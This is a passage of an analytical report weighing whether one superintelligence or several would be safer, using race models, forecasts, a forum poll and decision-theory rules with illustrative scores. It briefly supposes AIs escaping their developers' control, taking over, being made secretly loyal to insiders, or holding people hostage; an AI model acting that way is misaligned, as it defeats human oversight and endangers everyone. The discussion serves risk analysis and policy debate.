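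Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite conclusion in 2024. He argued that the United States should get well ahead and then use part of its lead to work on safety. The race model gives him some support, because in it the leader takes more care the further ahead it is, if all the competitors know each other's ability. But Rendall and colleagues point out that his plan assumes China won't attack first and Washington will want to use its lead this way. They see little sign of that willingness in the current administration's policies.

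They also question whether the two countries are racing at all. They don't see the secrecy and tight control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and China doesn't appear, at least in public, to be trying to reach superintelligence first. The United States has repeatedly loosened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which would be odd in an all-out race. But talk of a race could start one if China came to believe it. Companies may race even when their governments don't, so developers would still be under pressure to cut corners even if Rendall and colleagues are right about China.

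One of their proposals, that states share any alignment method that works, could improve the odds of a good outcome whether the world ends up with one superintelligence or several. No state gains if a rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. However, a developer in a hurry might still not take the time to use a shared method.

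### One project or several

Some proposals would merge the leading Western AI developers into one project to reduce racing. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, Forethought, 2024) compares the effects a merger would have on racing, security and the concentration of power.

A merger would end competition between Western companies, although teams inside the project might still compete. In the 2013 race model, having fewer teams usually lowers the risk. Hadshar and Davidson think the safety benefit could be small because regulation could also restrain the companies, and because competition sometimes improves safety. Competing companies may look for flaws in one another's systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, or make safer products because customers want them.

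The effect on China is even harder to predict. Western developers might extend their lead by pooling their chips, and so be able to slow down later. But China might respond by merging its own projects or by blockading Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips. A single project might also become slow and bureaucratic. If politicians had created it to beat China, they might find it very hard to pause when a pause mattered most.

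The clearest disadvantage of a single project is that it concentrates power. It would have no Western competitor with the knowledge to expose wrongdoing. It would also have little commercial reason to sell its best AI widely, so everyone else would have less access to powerful tools, and it would probably work more closely with the government. Insiders could more easily make the AI secretly loyal to themselves. The government could write rules to prevent these things, for example by requiring the project to let many companies adapt and sell its models. But a monopoly can stop following the rules once it becomes powerful enough, whereas a company in a competitive market has to keep selling its products to survive.

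Merging the projects into one could improve security because there would be fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them. But a single project would be a more tempting target, and might provoke attacks before its defences were ready. Hadshar and Davidson think a merger is more likely to stop less capable thieves than to stop China, which would have the means and the strongest motive to steal the project's models.

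Their best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but they call this very uncertain. They think how well either arrangement is run matters more than the choice between one project and several.

They reach this conclusion partly because they put the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10 percent, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. In a hypothetical example, a merger cuts the risk of an AI takeover by a tenth but adds 3 percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship. Someone who thought the two outcomes equally bad would reject the merger if they put the takeover risk at 8 percent, because the merger would lower it by only 0.8 points. They would support the merger if they put the risk at 50 percent, because the reduction would then be 5 points.

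The number of projects can differ from the number of superintelligences that end up with power. A single Western project could exist alongside a Chinese one, which would make two centers of power. It could also produce several AIs with different goals that escape its control. If there were several projects, one could still pull ahead and rule alone.

Forethought suggests ways to stop the leading project from gaining a decisive advantage. Regulators could require it to give others cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or to sell competitors the models it had trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best. A government could apply such rules to one project or to several, and they may affect the number of poles more than merging projects would.

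### Published odds

Few people have published separate odds for worlds with one dominant power and worlds with several. The LessWrong essay *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* gives both, based on estimates of which outcome the leading AI project will try for and how likely each attempt is to avoid an existential catastrophe.

| Outcome | Chance that the leading project tries for it | Chance of avoiding catastrophe if it does | Chance of both |
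|---|---|---|---|
| Unipolar | 2/3 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Multipolar | 1/3 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

The remaining probability, about 58 percent, is of existential catastrophe, in which humanity dies out or permanently loses power. Attempts at a unipolar outcome account for 50 of those percentage points, and attempts at a multipolar outcome account for about 8.

According to the essay, unipolar attempts have poor odds because they require secrecy and speed. A rushed project has little time for safety, and other nuclear powers may sabotage or attack it if they discover it. If it succeeded, a few people would control everyone else and might misuse that power. The multipolar route requires inspections, treaties and trust, which are hard to achieve but give developers more time to be careful.

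The last column gives the multipolar outcome only a slightly higher probability than the unipolar one because the essay expects fewer projects to try for the multipolar one. The middle column matters more to anyone choosing which outcome to aim for, and it favours the multipolar attempt by 3 to 1. Even that column may not measure the effect of the choice, because states that can agree to share a superintelligence probably trust one another more to begin with, and their world might have turned out better on either route.

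The essay also differs from this report in calling an outcome multipolar if no *nation* has a decisive advantage before the end of the century. In its first example, the nuclear powers jointly build a single superintelligence, in one datacentre complex, that serves all their governments. By this report's definitions, that is a unipolar world. In another, a state wins the race and then gives up its advantage to share power with everyone. In a third, rivals hold one another back with threats of sabotage until they sign a treaty, which obedient superintelligences then enforce. Only the period before that treaty looks much like a lasting balance between rivals, and the treaty might be strong enough to create a singleton.

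The figures of one quarter and three quarters therefore compare racing with agreement more than they compare one superintelligence with several. They support the idea that the route to superintelligence matters, but they give little evidence about whether several superintelligences would treat people better than one.

They are also one person's guesses, not derived from data or a model. If half of unipolar attempts avoided catastrophe instead of a quarter, the unipolar outcome would have a probability of one third, making it more likely than the multipolar one. Estimates of the danger vary widely among people who have thought about it carefully. The essay's 58 percent is about six times the upper limit that Hadshar and Davidson put on doom from misalignment, though the 58 percent also covers other causes. Rendall and colleagues quote an earlier review in which Hadshar found it hard to be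 extremely confident either that misaligned, power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

### The poll on multipolar worlds

In June 2026 Brazilek and colleagues asked users of the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people interested in doing the most good, how much they agreed with seven statements about AI. One statement was that multipolar worlds will "compete away >90% of net value that would otherwise be preserved". Full agreement meant that a user thought this was definitely true, and mild disagreement meant that they thought it probably wasn't.

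The reasons people gave are more useful than their votes. Dawn Drescher agreed as strongly as the poll allowed, and felt that even this understated her view. She thought vast suffering was much more likely in a multipolar world, and would be far worse than losing 90 percent of the value. Ozzie Gooen thought fairly reasonable powers could have smart AIs negotiate for them. He thought people might well lose 90 percent of the value compared with what he would choose, but he blamed their values, whether there was one power or several. Bova thought competition between AIs could make races even more damaging, though the AIs might also find better ways to cooperate. On balance, he leaned towards expecting them to do worse than governments.

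Two voters could make the same prediction and vote in opposite ways, because it isn't clear what the 90 percent is a percentage of. Someone who thinks value grows in proportion to resources could agree with the statement and still expect everyone to live wonderfully, as in common-sense utopia, but someone who thinks good lives for everyone are most of what matters would agree only if they expected most people to have terrible lives.

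The poll also asked people to spend only two minutes on all seven statements, or about 17 seconds on each. The same research group, CaML, ran a follow-up, *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*. Vasco Grilo commented on it that his answers to such statements could range from strong agreement to strong disagreement depending on the definitions, and that he didn't trust forecasts people make in a few minutes about questions this hard. CaML acknowledges in its report on the follow-up, *What Is the Alignment Community Thinking*, that people who chose to answer on that forum may not represent alignment researchers. It also couldn't tell voters who had no idea from voters who had thought carefully and settled on the middle of the scale.

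## Combining outcomes and odds into a ranking

If several superintelligences would be better than one in the best, intermediate and worst cases, it seems to follow that they would be better overall. Decision theorists call this kind of reasoning dominance, which means choosing the option that does better whatever happens. It is attractive because it needs no probabilities. Wu relies on it, moving straight from comparing the three cases to how people can bring several AIs about, for example by shutting down any AI that makes a breakthrough in drug development and starts buying the raw materials.

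### When dominance fails

Suppose Wu is right about all three cases. The scores and odds below are illustrative, and the scores run from 0 for extinction to 100 for the best reachable future.

| | Best | Intermediate | Worst | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unipolar scores | 95 | 40 | 0 | |
| Multipolar scores | 100 | 50 | 5 | |
| Different odds: unipolar | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 55.5 |
| Different odds: multipolar | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 42 |
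| Same odds in both worlds | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | Unipolar 44.5, multipolar 51.5 |

Expected value is the sum of each score multiplied by its probability. With different odds for each world, the unipolar world gets 0.5 × 95 + 0.2 × 40 + 0.3 × 0 = 55.5, and the multipolar world gets 0.2 × 100 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.4 × 5 = 42. The unipolar world ranks 13.5 points ahead even though the multipolar world scores higher in every case. The multipolar world gains 7 points from its higher scores, weighted by its own odds, but loses 20.5 because those odds are worse.

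A small difference in odds between the two worlds can change the ranking. With the same odds in both, the world with several AIs leads by 7 points, but it loses the whole lead if just over 7 percentage points of its probability move from the best case to the worst. This happens because the gap between a good future and a terrible one is much wider than the gap between the two worlds in any one case.

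Wu's argument doesn't need equal odds, though. It works if several AIs are at least as likely as one to reach the best case and no more likely to reach the worst. The odds could also strongly favour several AIs. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* gives a multipolar attempt a 75 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe and a unipolar one 25 percent. If the futures that avoid catastrophe divide equally between best and intermediate, one AI scores about 17 and several score 57.5. However, the essay's odds mainly compare racing with agreement.

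An everyday example shows why ignoring the odds is a mistake. In the textbook chapter *Decision Theory*, Titelbaum borrows the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. The student thinks studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he shouldn't study. He has forgotten that studying makes him more likely to pass.

Titelbaum also describes an example by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which a country decides whether to arm itself with nuclear weapons, knowing that its rival will do the same. If both arm, war scores −100 and peace 0. If both disarm, war scores −50 and peace 50. Disarming therefore scores higher in both war and peace. But a believer in nuclear deterrence might put the chance of war at 10 percent if both arm and 80 percent if both disarm. Arming then has an expected value of −10 and disarming −30. One can favour disarmament by rejecting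 those probabilities, but it isn't enough to point out that disarming scores higher whether or not there is a war.

### Conditions that the choice can't change

In *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, Schmidtz and Wright (2008) think dominance reasoning is safe only if the possibilities can be divided so that the choice doesn't affect how likely each one is and one option is best in all of them.

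They apply this to smoking. To put numbers on their example, suppose avoiding cancer is worth 100 and the pleasure of smoking is worth 1. If the possibilities are "gets cancer" and "doesn't get cancer", smoking scores higher in both, by 1 to 0 with cancer and by 101 to 100 without it. A better division is "smoking causes cancer" and "smoking doesn't cause cancer". A non-smoker then scores 100 either way, while a smoker scores 1 if smoking causes cancer and 101 if it doesn't. Smoking no longer scores higher in both, so the decision depends, as it should, on whether smoking causes cancer.

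Whether alignment is easy or hard can play the same part in the choice between one AI and several. These scores are again illustrative:

| | Alignment is easy | Alignment is hard | Lowest score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One superintelligence | 95 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Several superintelligences | 70 | 20 | 20 | 25 |

"Easy" has to describe something that the choice between one AI and several doesn't affect. "Developers solve alignment in time" doesn't meet this requirement, because a race to build one AI might leave them less time. "Today's methods would work if developers had two years to apply them" is much better, because it would still be true even if a race left developers with less than two years.

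Each score in the table is an average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains a two-stage method for calculating expected value, proposed by the philosopher Brian Skyrms. The first stage takes each combination of factors that a choice can't influence and averages over the factors it can. The second stage averages the results across those combinations. For example, if alignment is hard, several AIs might have a one-third chance of the intermediate case (50) and a two-thirds chance of the worst (5), for an average of 20. If alignment is easy, one AI might be certain to reach the best case (95).

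The other two scores can also be averages of the six scores in Wu's comparison. Several AIs with easy alignment score 70 if they have a 49 percent chance of the best case, 41 percent of the intermediate and 10 percent of the worst, perhaps because well-meaning AIs sometimes go to war. One AI with hard alignment scores 5 if it has a one-in-eight chance of the intermediate case and otherwise ends in the worst. So several AIs can do better than one in all three of Wu's comparisons and still be the worse choice if alignment is easy.

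The odds may depend on trust as well as alignment. Governments that share a superintelligence might have good odds because they already trusted each other. Schmidtz and Wright retell an analogous example by the philosopher Robert Nozick. Joe's father is either Stu, who died of an inherited disease that goes with a talent for academic work, or Tom, who didn't have the disease. Joe would be foolish to give up an academic career to avoid the disease, because his career can't change who his father is. In the same way, a government surrounded by enemies couldn't get the good odds of trusting governments merely by deciding to share. The ranking could allow for this by using four conditions instead of two, with alignment easy or hard and trust high or low.

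### Expected value

If *p* is the chance that alignment is easy, one AI has an expected value of 5 + 90*p* and several have 20 + 50*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 37.5 percent. At 30 percent, several AIs have the higher expected value, 35 to 32, and at 50 percent, one AI does, 50 to 45. Ranking the two options only requires judging whether *p* is above or below 37.5 percent.

The simplest argument for using expected value is that it gives the best average over many similar decisions. That argument is weak here because humanity will probably make this choice only once. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* presents the argument from representation theorems as the most compelling. These theorems show that anyone whose preferences are rich and consistent enough can be described as maximising expected value, whether or not they calculate it.

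People often have preferences that break the conditions of these theorems. The economist Maurice Allais found a case that Titelbaum presents as a lottery with 100 tickets. One gamble pays $1 million on every ticket. The other pays nothing on one ticket, $5 million on ten and $1 million on the remaining 89. Many people prefer the certain million. If both gambles instead pay nothing on those 89 tickets, many of the same people switch to the gamble with a chance of $5 million, even though both gambles changed in the same way. Nobody who maximises expected value would switch, however they valued the money.

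Defenders of expected value call this pattern irrational, but Allais thought it reasonable, and some philosophers have built theories that allow it. In Lara Buchak's theory, people who dislike risk can give extra weight to bad results. Suppose someone squares the chance of the better result, so that a 50 percent chance counts as 25 percent. One AI then scores 5 + 90*p² and several score 20 + 50*p², where p is the chance of easy alignment, so one AI wins only if p is above about 61 percent. A follower of Buchak would have to measure the scores differently, though, because the scale used here already assumes that people rank options by expected value when they know the odds.

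### Choosing without probabilities

The scale doesn't settle how to rank the outcomes when the odds are unknown. One old answer, which Gustafsson calls the Laplace rule, is to treat every condition as equally likely, but the ranking then depends on how the conditions are divided. With two conditions, one AI scores 50 and several score 45. If hard alignment is split in two, according to whether it is hard because AIs hide their goals or because nobody can specify good ones, there are three equally likely conditions. One AI then scores 35 and several score about 36.7, so the ranking reverses with no new information about AI.

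**Maximin** avoids this problem by comparing only each option's lowest score, so it favours several AIs by 20 to 5. The rule seems sensible if a bad result would be permanent and nobody can say how likely it is. But it would still favour several AIs if their score with easy alignment fell from 70 to 21. That choice would score 74 points lower than a single AI if alignment is easy, and 15 points higher if it is hard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) calls this kind of maximin, which compares expected values, "arguably much too cautious". If the rule compared single futures instead of averages, it might not favour either world, because both could end in the same extreme misery.

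**Minimax regret** measures how many points each option falls short of the best one in the same condition, then picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. If alignment is easy, several AIs score 95 − 70 = 25 points less than one. If it is hard, one AI scores 20 − 5 = 15 points less than several. The rule therefore favours one AI. Unlike maximin, it takes missed opportunities into account.

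But adding an option can reverse the choice between the other two. Suppose governments could also ban superintelligence, and a ban scored 40 whether alignment was easy or hard. The largest regret for one AI rises to 35, because the ban scores 35 points more when alignment is hard. The largest regret for several AIs stays at 25, and for the ban it is 55. Several AIs are now the best choice under minimax regret, which is strange because with these scores they never have the highest expected value. The ban has the highest expected value if the chance of easy alignment is below about 39 percent, and one AI does if the chance is higher.

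The **Hurwicz rule** ranks options by a weighted average of their highest and lowest scores, as a compromise between optimism and pessimism. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed it in 1951 for decisions in which the evidence is too weak to support probabilities. The person deciding chooses a weight, *α*, for the highest score, and the lowest score gets the remaining 1 − *α*. One AI scores 5 + 90*α* and several score 20 + 50*α*, so one AI ranks higher if *α* is above 0.375.

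This is the same threshold as for expected value, but only because there are two conditions and both options do better when alignment is easy. The weight *α* describes how optimistic or cautious the chooser is, and no discovery about AI could show it to be wrong. With more conditions, the Hurwicz rule ignores every outcome between the best and the worst. Suppose alignment could also be moderately hard, in which case one AI would score 90 and several would score 25. With *α* at 0.3, several AIs still rank higher, at 35 to 32.

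Hurwicz showed that this neglect of the middle follows from some innocent-looking assumptions. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (Pettigrew, 2020) gives a simplified proof. The proof assumes, among other things, that it doesn't matter which condition produces which score, and that merging two conditions makes no difference if each option scores the same in both. Pettigrew finds the focus on extremes too restrictive, and *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) considers how to treat the scores in between. One could also give the middle score a weight. With weights of 0.3 for the highest, 0.3 for the middle and 0.4 for the lowest, one AI wins by 57.5 to 36.5.

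Maximin and the Hurwicz rule both support Wu's conclusion when applied to Wu's three cases. Several AIs have the higher worst score, by 5 to 0, and they win by 5 points on the Hurwicz rule whatever weight is given to the best and worst cases. But neither rule uses the odds, which were the reason the dominance argument failed. Someone who thinks a single AI is more likely to reach the best case already knows something about the odds and has no good reason to ignore it.

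### No rule has every advantage

Decision theorists have compared these rules by listing the conditions a good rule should meet, an approach that goes back at least to Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, proves that no rule can meet five attractive conditions at once. The proof needs only three options:

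| | Condition 1 | Condition 2a | Condition 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Option B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Option C | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose 2a and 2b are really one condition split in two. Before the split, A scored 2 in condition 1 and 1 in condition 2, while B scored 1 and 2. If we have no reason to think either condition is more likely, A and B are equally good, and they remain equally good after the split if splitting a condition makes no difference. B and C are also equally good, because they have the same three scores in a different order. A and C must then be equally good. But C should be better than A, because it scores the same in conditions 1 and 2b and higher in 2a.

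No rule can meet every requirement. Under the Laplace rule, splitting a condition in two can change the ranking. Maximin and the Hurwicz rule can treat C as no better than A. Minimax regret can do that too, and under it an extra option can also change how two others compare, as the ban did. Gustafsson would rather accept that splitting matters, and suggests treating two conditions as different only if some possible option would have different outcomes in them. He concedes that this would probably produce an enormous number of conditions.

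His proof weakens a common objection to using rough probabilities for AI. Critics can fairly say that equal odds for easy and hard alignment depend on how one divides up the possibilities. But maximin and minimax regret also have serious faults, and switching to either may discard what little the critics know.

A better way to handle partial knowledge is to use a range of probabilities. Suppose someone thinks the chance of easy alignment is between 20 and 60 percent. The expected value is then between 23 and 59 for one AI and between 30 and 50 for several. A cautious person could compare the lowest values and choose several. The Encyclopedia also describes a rule that gives some weight to the highest values, and in this example one AI ranks higher if that weight is above about 44 percent. If the range were 40 to 60 percent, one AI would have the higher expected value throughout, and even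 a cautious person would choose it. So research that narrowed the range could settle the choice without producing a precise estimate.

### When the stakes are extreme

Expected value can also give great weight to very unlikely outcomes. Suppose that if alignment is hard, several AIs have an extra one-in-a-thousand chance of creating a future that scores −20,000, perhaps by carrying out a threat. That would lower their score from 20 to about 0, and one AI would rank higher whether alignment was easy or hard. Some people will think a possible hell should count this much, but others won't want the decision to depend on a probability that nobody can tell apart from one in ten thousand.

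A different kind of caution is to follow the precautionary principle and guard against catastrophe even when doing so lowers expected value. One way to make the principle precise is to rank options by their risk of catastrophe and consider their other effects only to break ties. Under this rule, no chance of something good, however large, can make up for even a slightly higher risk of catastrophe.

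Whether such a rule favours one AI or several depends on the odds. With the different odds in Wu's three cases, the worst case has a 30 percent chance with one AI and a 40 percent chance with several, so the rule favours one. If the odds are the same in both worlds, the tie-break favours several. If the chances were 30 and 30.1 percent, the rule would favour one AI however much better the other futures were with several. The philosopher Orri Stefánsson objects that theories of this kind are too sensitive to trivial differences when harms come in degrees, as the harms of misrule do. Defenders of these theories have replied, and the Encyclopedia suggests that the approach might still help people who have little information or time to calculate.

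Other philosophers treat precaution as advice on how to set up a decision rather than how to make it. They recommend looking for every available option and describing the possible results in detail before applying any rule. For superintelligence, that means asking whether one AI and several are the only choices. If the ban is included, with its illustrative score of 40, someone using maximin would choose it over both.

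## Testing whether the ranking holds

In the example with different odds for each world, one superintelligence scored 55.5 and several scored 42. That ranking depends on six invented scores and six invented probabilities. Nobody can replace these with measured values, but we can find out which of them matter by changing them and seeing when the ranking reverses.

### One input at a time

The simplest test changes one number, leaves the others alone and looks for the value at which the two worlds tie. One AI starts 13.5 points ahead. Several AIs end up in their worst case 40 percent of the time, so each point added to the score of that case raises their expected value by 0.4. Closing the gap would take 33.75 extra points. The other flip values come from similar sums:

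| Number changed | Starting value | Value at which the order flips |
|---|---|---|
| Several AIs' best score | 100 | None (it would have to be 167.5) |
| Several AIs' intermediate score | 50 | 83.75 |
| Several AIs' worst score | 5 | 38.75 |
| One AI's worst score | 0 | −45 |
| One AI's chance of the best case, with the rest going to the worst | 50% | About 36% |
| Several AIs' chance of the best case, taken from the worst | 20% | About 34% |

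A flip value means little unless it is compared with plausible values. No score can be above 100, so raising the best case for several AIs cannot reverse this ranking. A worst case of 39 would be almost as good as one AI's intermediate case, so it would hardly count as a worst case. But a shift of 14 percentage points in probability is small for a forecast that nobody can make precisely. In this example, arguing about the odds is therefore much more useful than arguing about how good the best case would be.

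The option a decision rule favours can change too. Suppose several AIs' worst case scores −50 instead of 5, because half the futures in it are lasting misery at −100 and the other half are extinction. The worst case has a probability of 0.4, so their expected value falls by 0.4 × 55 = 22, from 42 to 20. One AI already led on expected value, so its lead grows. But maximin switches from favouring several AIs, whose lowest score was 5 against 0 for one AI, to favouring one AI, by 0 to −50. It would switch at any score below 0, however unlikely the worst case was.

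If both worlds had the same odds (0.3, 0.4 and 0.3), several AIs would have a higher expected value than one, 51.5 compared with 44.5. They would lose that lead if their worst case scored less than about −18.

### Inputs that move together

Testing one number at a time can mislead, because a single fact about the world often changes several numbers. If one AI's worst case falls from 0 to −50, the expected value of having one AI falls to 40.5, below the 42 for several. But whatever made that case worse might also affect the world with several AIs. For example, medicine that let a tyrant keep victims alive in pain would also let a hostile AI do this to hostages. If both worst cases are −50, one AI ranks first again, by 40.5 to 20.

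Two changes can also reverse the ranking together when neither would alone. Suppose defence is easier than expected. Several AIs would then fight less, which might move 8 percentage points of probability from their worst case to their best. A single AI could then take over only after an exceptionally fast jump in ability, which would leave little time for safety, so 8 points might move from its best case to its worst. Together, these shifts would put several AIs ahead by 49.6 to 47.9.

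According to Clubic, a French technology site, Altman thinks many founders of AI companies trust only themselves to build superintelligence, because the stakes seem so high. If he is right, distrust creates more competitors and more enmity between them. In the 2013 race model, each of these can make a disaster more likely, and the two together can be worse than either alone.

### What the ranking depends on most

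The table gives the usual effect of raising each input, and a circumstance in which the effect would be different.

| Input raised | Usually favours | Because | Unless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of alignment | Several, then neither | A single ruler is more likely to be misaligned, and in the extreme all AIs are | One hostile AI is enough to kill everyone |
| Similarity between AIs | Neither | They succeed or fail together | Several AIs also bring dangers of their own, such as war |
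| Advantage of defence over attack | Several | Rivals gain less by attacking | The defences protect AIs but not people |
| Ability to keep agreements | Several | Rivals can avoid wars and threats | They agree to divide what people own |
| Control by a few people | Several | Nobody can remove a bad ruler | The few represent many people and can check one another |
| Number of poles | Several, then one | People have more possible allies, but there are also more possible attackers | Each AI has few rivals, or all obey common rules |
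| Time horizon | One | A balance has longer to collapse | The yearly risk falls, or the ruler's goals drift |
| Weight given to suffering | One | Rivals may use people as hostages | The single ruler is more likely to be cruel |

The difficulty of alignment affects how much the number of AIs matters. Suppose one aligned AI is enough to protect people. If each AI independently has a 1 percent chance of being aligned, people are safe about 10 percent of the time with ten AIs and 1 percent with one. If the chance is 23 percent, they are safe about 93 percent of the time with ten and 23 percent with one, which is about as wide as the gap gets. At 99 percent, people are almost certainly safe either way. The choice therefore matters most to people who think alignment could go either way. MIRI (2025), the research institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, imagines a single project under tight international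 control, with all other development banned, and writes: "By far the likeliest outcome of this is that we all die." Someone who agrees has little reason to care whether there is one AI or several.

Similarity between AIs can reverse the ranking only if the two worlds also differ in some other way, for example because several AIs might go to war. Suppose each AI has a 10 percent chance of being aligned and one aligned AI is enough, but ten AIs also have a 30 percent chance of fighting a war that kills everyone. If their alignment is independent, people are safe about 46 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent under a single AI. If their alignment is perfectly correlated, so that they are either all aligned or all misaligned, people are safe only 7 percent of the time. A single AI is safer when the chance of perfect correlation, rather than independence, is above about 92 percent.

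Better defences might protect AIs from one another and leave people exposed. Hardening a datacentre makes a first strike on it less tempting, but doesn't protect people from an engineered disease. It also makes it harder for a friendly AI to destroy a hostile one before the hostile one attacks people. Defence also affects how likely a unipolar world is. *Against racing to AGI* questions whether the winner of a race could completely dominate the losers. If it couldn't, a race would be less likely to end with a single power.

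Governments and AIs may differ greatly in how well they keep agreements. The AI researcher known as davidad once had a plan for safe AI that assumed the world would coordinate to make everyone use it. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he has given up that hope, mainly because of China's enormous effort to overcome its chip shortage. Yet he has lowered his estimate of the chance of doom to 5 percent. He expects some AIs to go rogue and many to be aligned, and is working on mathematical tools that aligned AIs could use to prove things. So someone can be very pessimistic about treaties between states and still expect a world with many AIs to go fairly well.

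Who directs the AIs may matter more than how many there are. Introducing a September 2025 interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, Luisa Rodriguez describes a world in which a handful of superintelligences would control the robot armies and the information people see. Kokotajlo puts the odds of a better future, in which democratic processes decide what the AIs value, at roughly 25 to 30 percent. Going from one AI to five changes little for ordinary people if none of the five answers to them. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) compares the number of people represented. Replacing one dictator with a government that represents a hundred million people multiplies that number by a hundred million, while going from hundreds of millions to everyone alive multiplies it by only about ten.

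The effects of having several superintelligent AIs depend on how many there are. With two, a single victory ends the balance of power, and no third AI can help the loser. With more, the number of possible wars grows quickly. Suppose the AIs divide the world's resources equally, each pair has a 1 in 10,000 chance of war each year, and a war destroys everything both sides own. The expected yearly loss is 0.01 percent of all resources with two AIs, 0.09 percent with ten and about 10 percent with a thousand. If each of the thousand could go to war with only ten others, the loss would fall to 0.1 percent. An attack could also spread beyond the two sides. If each AI had a 1 in 1,000 chance of releasing a disease that killed everyone, the total risk would be 0.2 percent with two AIs, 1 percent with ten and 63 percent with a thousand.

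A longer time horizon counts against a balance of power that might collapse, but only if the danger persists. Suppose a balance is worth 80 if it lasts the whole period being considered and 0 if it collapses, while a single ruler is worth 50 on average. With a 1 percent chance of collapse each year, the balance is better over periods of up to about 47 years. But if the yearly risk halves every decade, the balance has about an 82 percent chance of never collapsing, so it is worth at least about 65 over any period.

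Giving more weight to suffering can favour either world. In the example where one AI leads by 55.5 to 42, lasting misery might make up a tenth of the worst futures with one AI and a twentieth of those with several. Misery would then have a 3 percent chance with one AI and a 2 percent chance with several. Scoring those futures at −100 barely affects the comparison, but several AIs move ahead once the score falls below about −1,360. The greater the weight on suffering, the more the ranking depends on which world is more likely to contain misery.

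### Mistakes that changing the numbers won't reveal

A comparison can also go wrong by setting the best case in one world against the average case in the other. In the same example, several AIs score 100 at best and 42 on average, while one AI scores 95 at best and 55.5 on average. Comparing either world's best case with the other's average makes the former look far better, even though the figures are correct. An easy check is to swap the two worlds and repeat the argument. If it supports the opposite conclusion equally well, it gives no reason to prefer either world.

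Plans for a single project are prone to this mistake. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes seven features to reduce the risks if the US government takes direct control of AGI development. A fair comparison would set a project with all seven against private companies under equally careful regulation, rather than today's light oversight, or a typical government project against typical companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) discusses what properties any project to build advanced AI should have and assesses several kinds of project against them. It finds that both corporate and national projects would lack legitimacy once they made decisions for all humanity, though corporate ones are the most feasible because they already exist.

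Another mistake is to treat a temporary state as permanent, as Wu does by defining multi-AI competition as stable. A single project can also be temporary. Forethought describes how a project set up to build AGI could become a world government without anyone planning it, if its AI improved quickly enough and for long enough without outside help. A private company is less likely to become one, because its own government could take it over first. Readers can spot this mistake by asking what would end each arrangement and what would replace it. If nobody has answered, the score covers only the time the arrangement lasts.

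People also trust detailed stories because they are vivid, but each detail is another thing that has to happen. A story with ten steps, each 80 percent likely if the earlier ones have happened, has only about an 11 percent chance of coming true. This applies equally to stories in which an AI kills everyone and to stories in which rival AIs keep one another honest. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, which claims no special knowledge of AI, makes a similar complaint about numbers and calls for examining the actual routes to catastrophe and the assumptions behind precise-looking estimates.

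A danger can be worth taking seriously even if every story about it is unlikely. Five independent routes to the same disaster, each with a 5 percent chance, would together give about a 23 percent chance of at least one happening. A useful test is to remove details from a story one at a time and check whether the outcome still follows. Critch's story of runaway companies passes this test because all his versions end the same way, though the danger may still depend on assumptions they share.

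### The case for many AIs

In *Plural AI*, the computer scientist and novelist Naam (2026) argues for spreading powerful AI as widely as possible because "Concentration of power is the greatest risk." His family left Egypt, then a dictatorship, when he was three, and he grew up hearing how its government lied to its citizens. He thinks AI is more like the printing press than like nuclear weapons. He recalls that Pope Alexander VI warned in 1501 that printing could spread serious evils and concluded that it was necessary to control the presses. Naam thinks the Pope had good reason to fear for his institution, but not for the world.

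Naam expects software defence to beat attack in the long run, provided defenders have good AI tools, though he thinks attackers are ahead for now and break-ins will get worse. He wants people to have AIs from different developers check one another. He thinks competition among several companies that keep their models private would already be much safer than a monopoly, and that models anyone can download would add further protection. According to his interviewers, he also thinks AI models lack the features that lock customers into an operating system, so a monopoly should not be easy to keep.

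His position therefore depends mostly on who directs the AIs, whether defenders beat attackers and whether different models make different mistakes. If attackers are ahead for now, it matters a great deal whether superintelligence arrives before defenders catch up. Models from different developers also make many of the same errors today, which weakens the checks he hopes for.

Naam says history favours plural societies over concentrated power, and that anyone who thinks AI is an exception needs extremely strong evidence, not just hypothetical dangers. But the free societies he admires are mostly democracies, in which people compete under a government that can overrule any of them. By Bostrom's definition, such a government is a singleton within its own borders. Its success is good evidence for dividing power under a common authority, but much weaker evidence for a world where no authority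 can restrain the strongest powers, which is closer to the history of relations between states. One reader also objected that diversity isn't good in itself, giving a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as an example.

When asked what evidence would change his preference, Naam said he would have to believe "an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk." That belief is one of the inputs that can reverse the ranking, but it leaves out some of the ways a world with many AIs could fail. In Critch's story, for example, no single model has to be able to kill everyone. The evidence might also come too late, if the clearest sign that a model could cause extinction was an attempt to do so.

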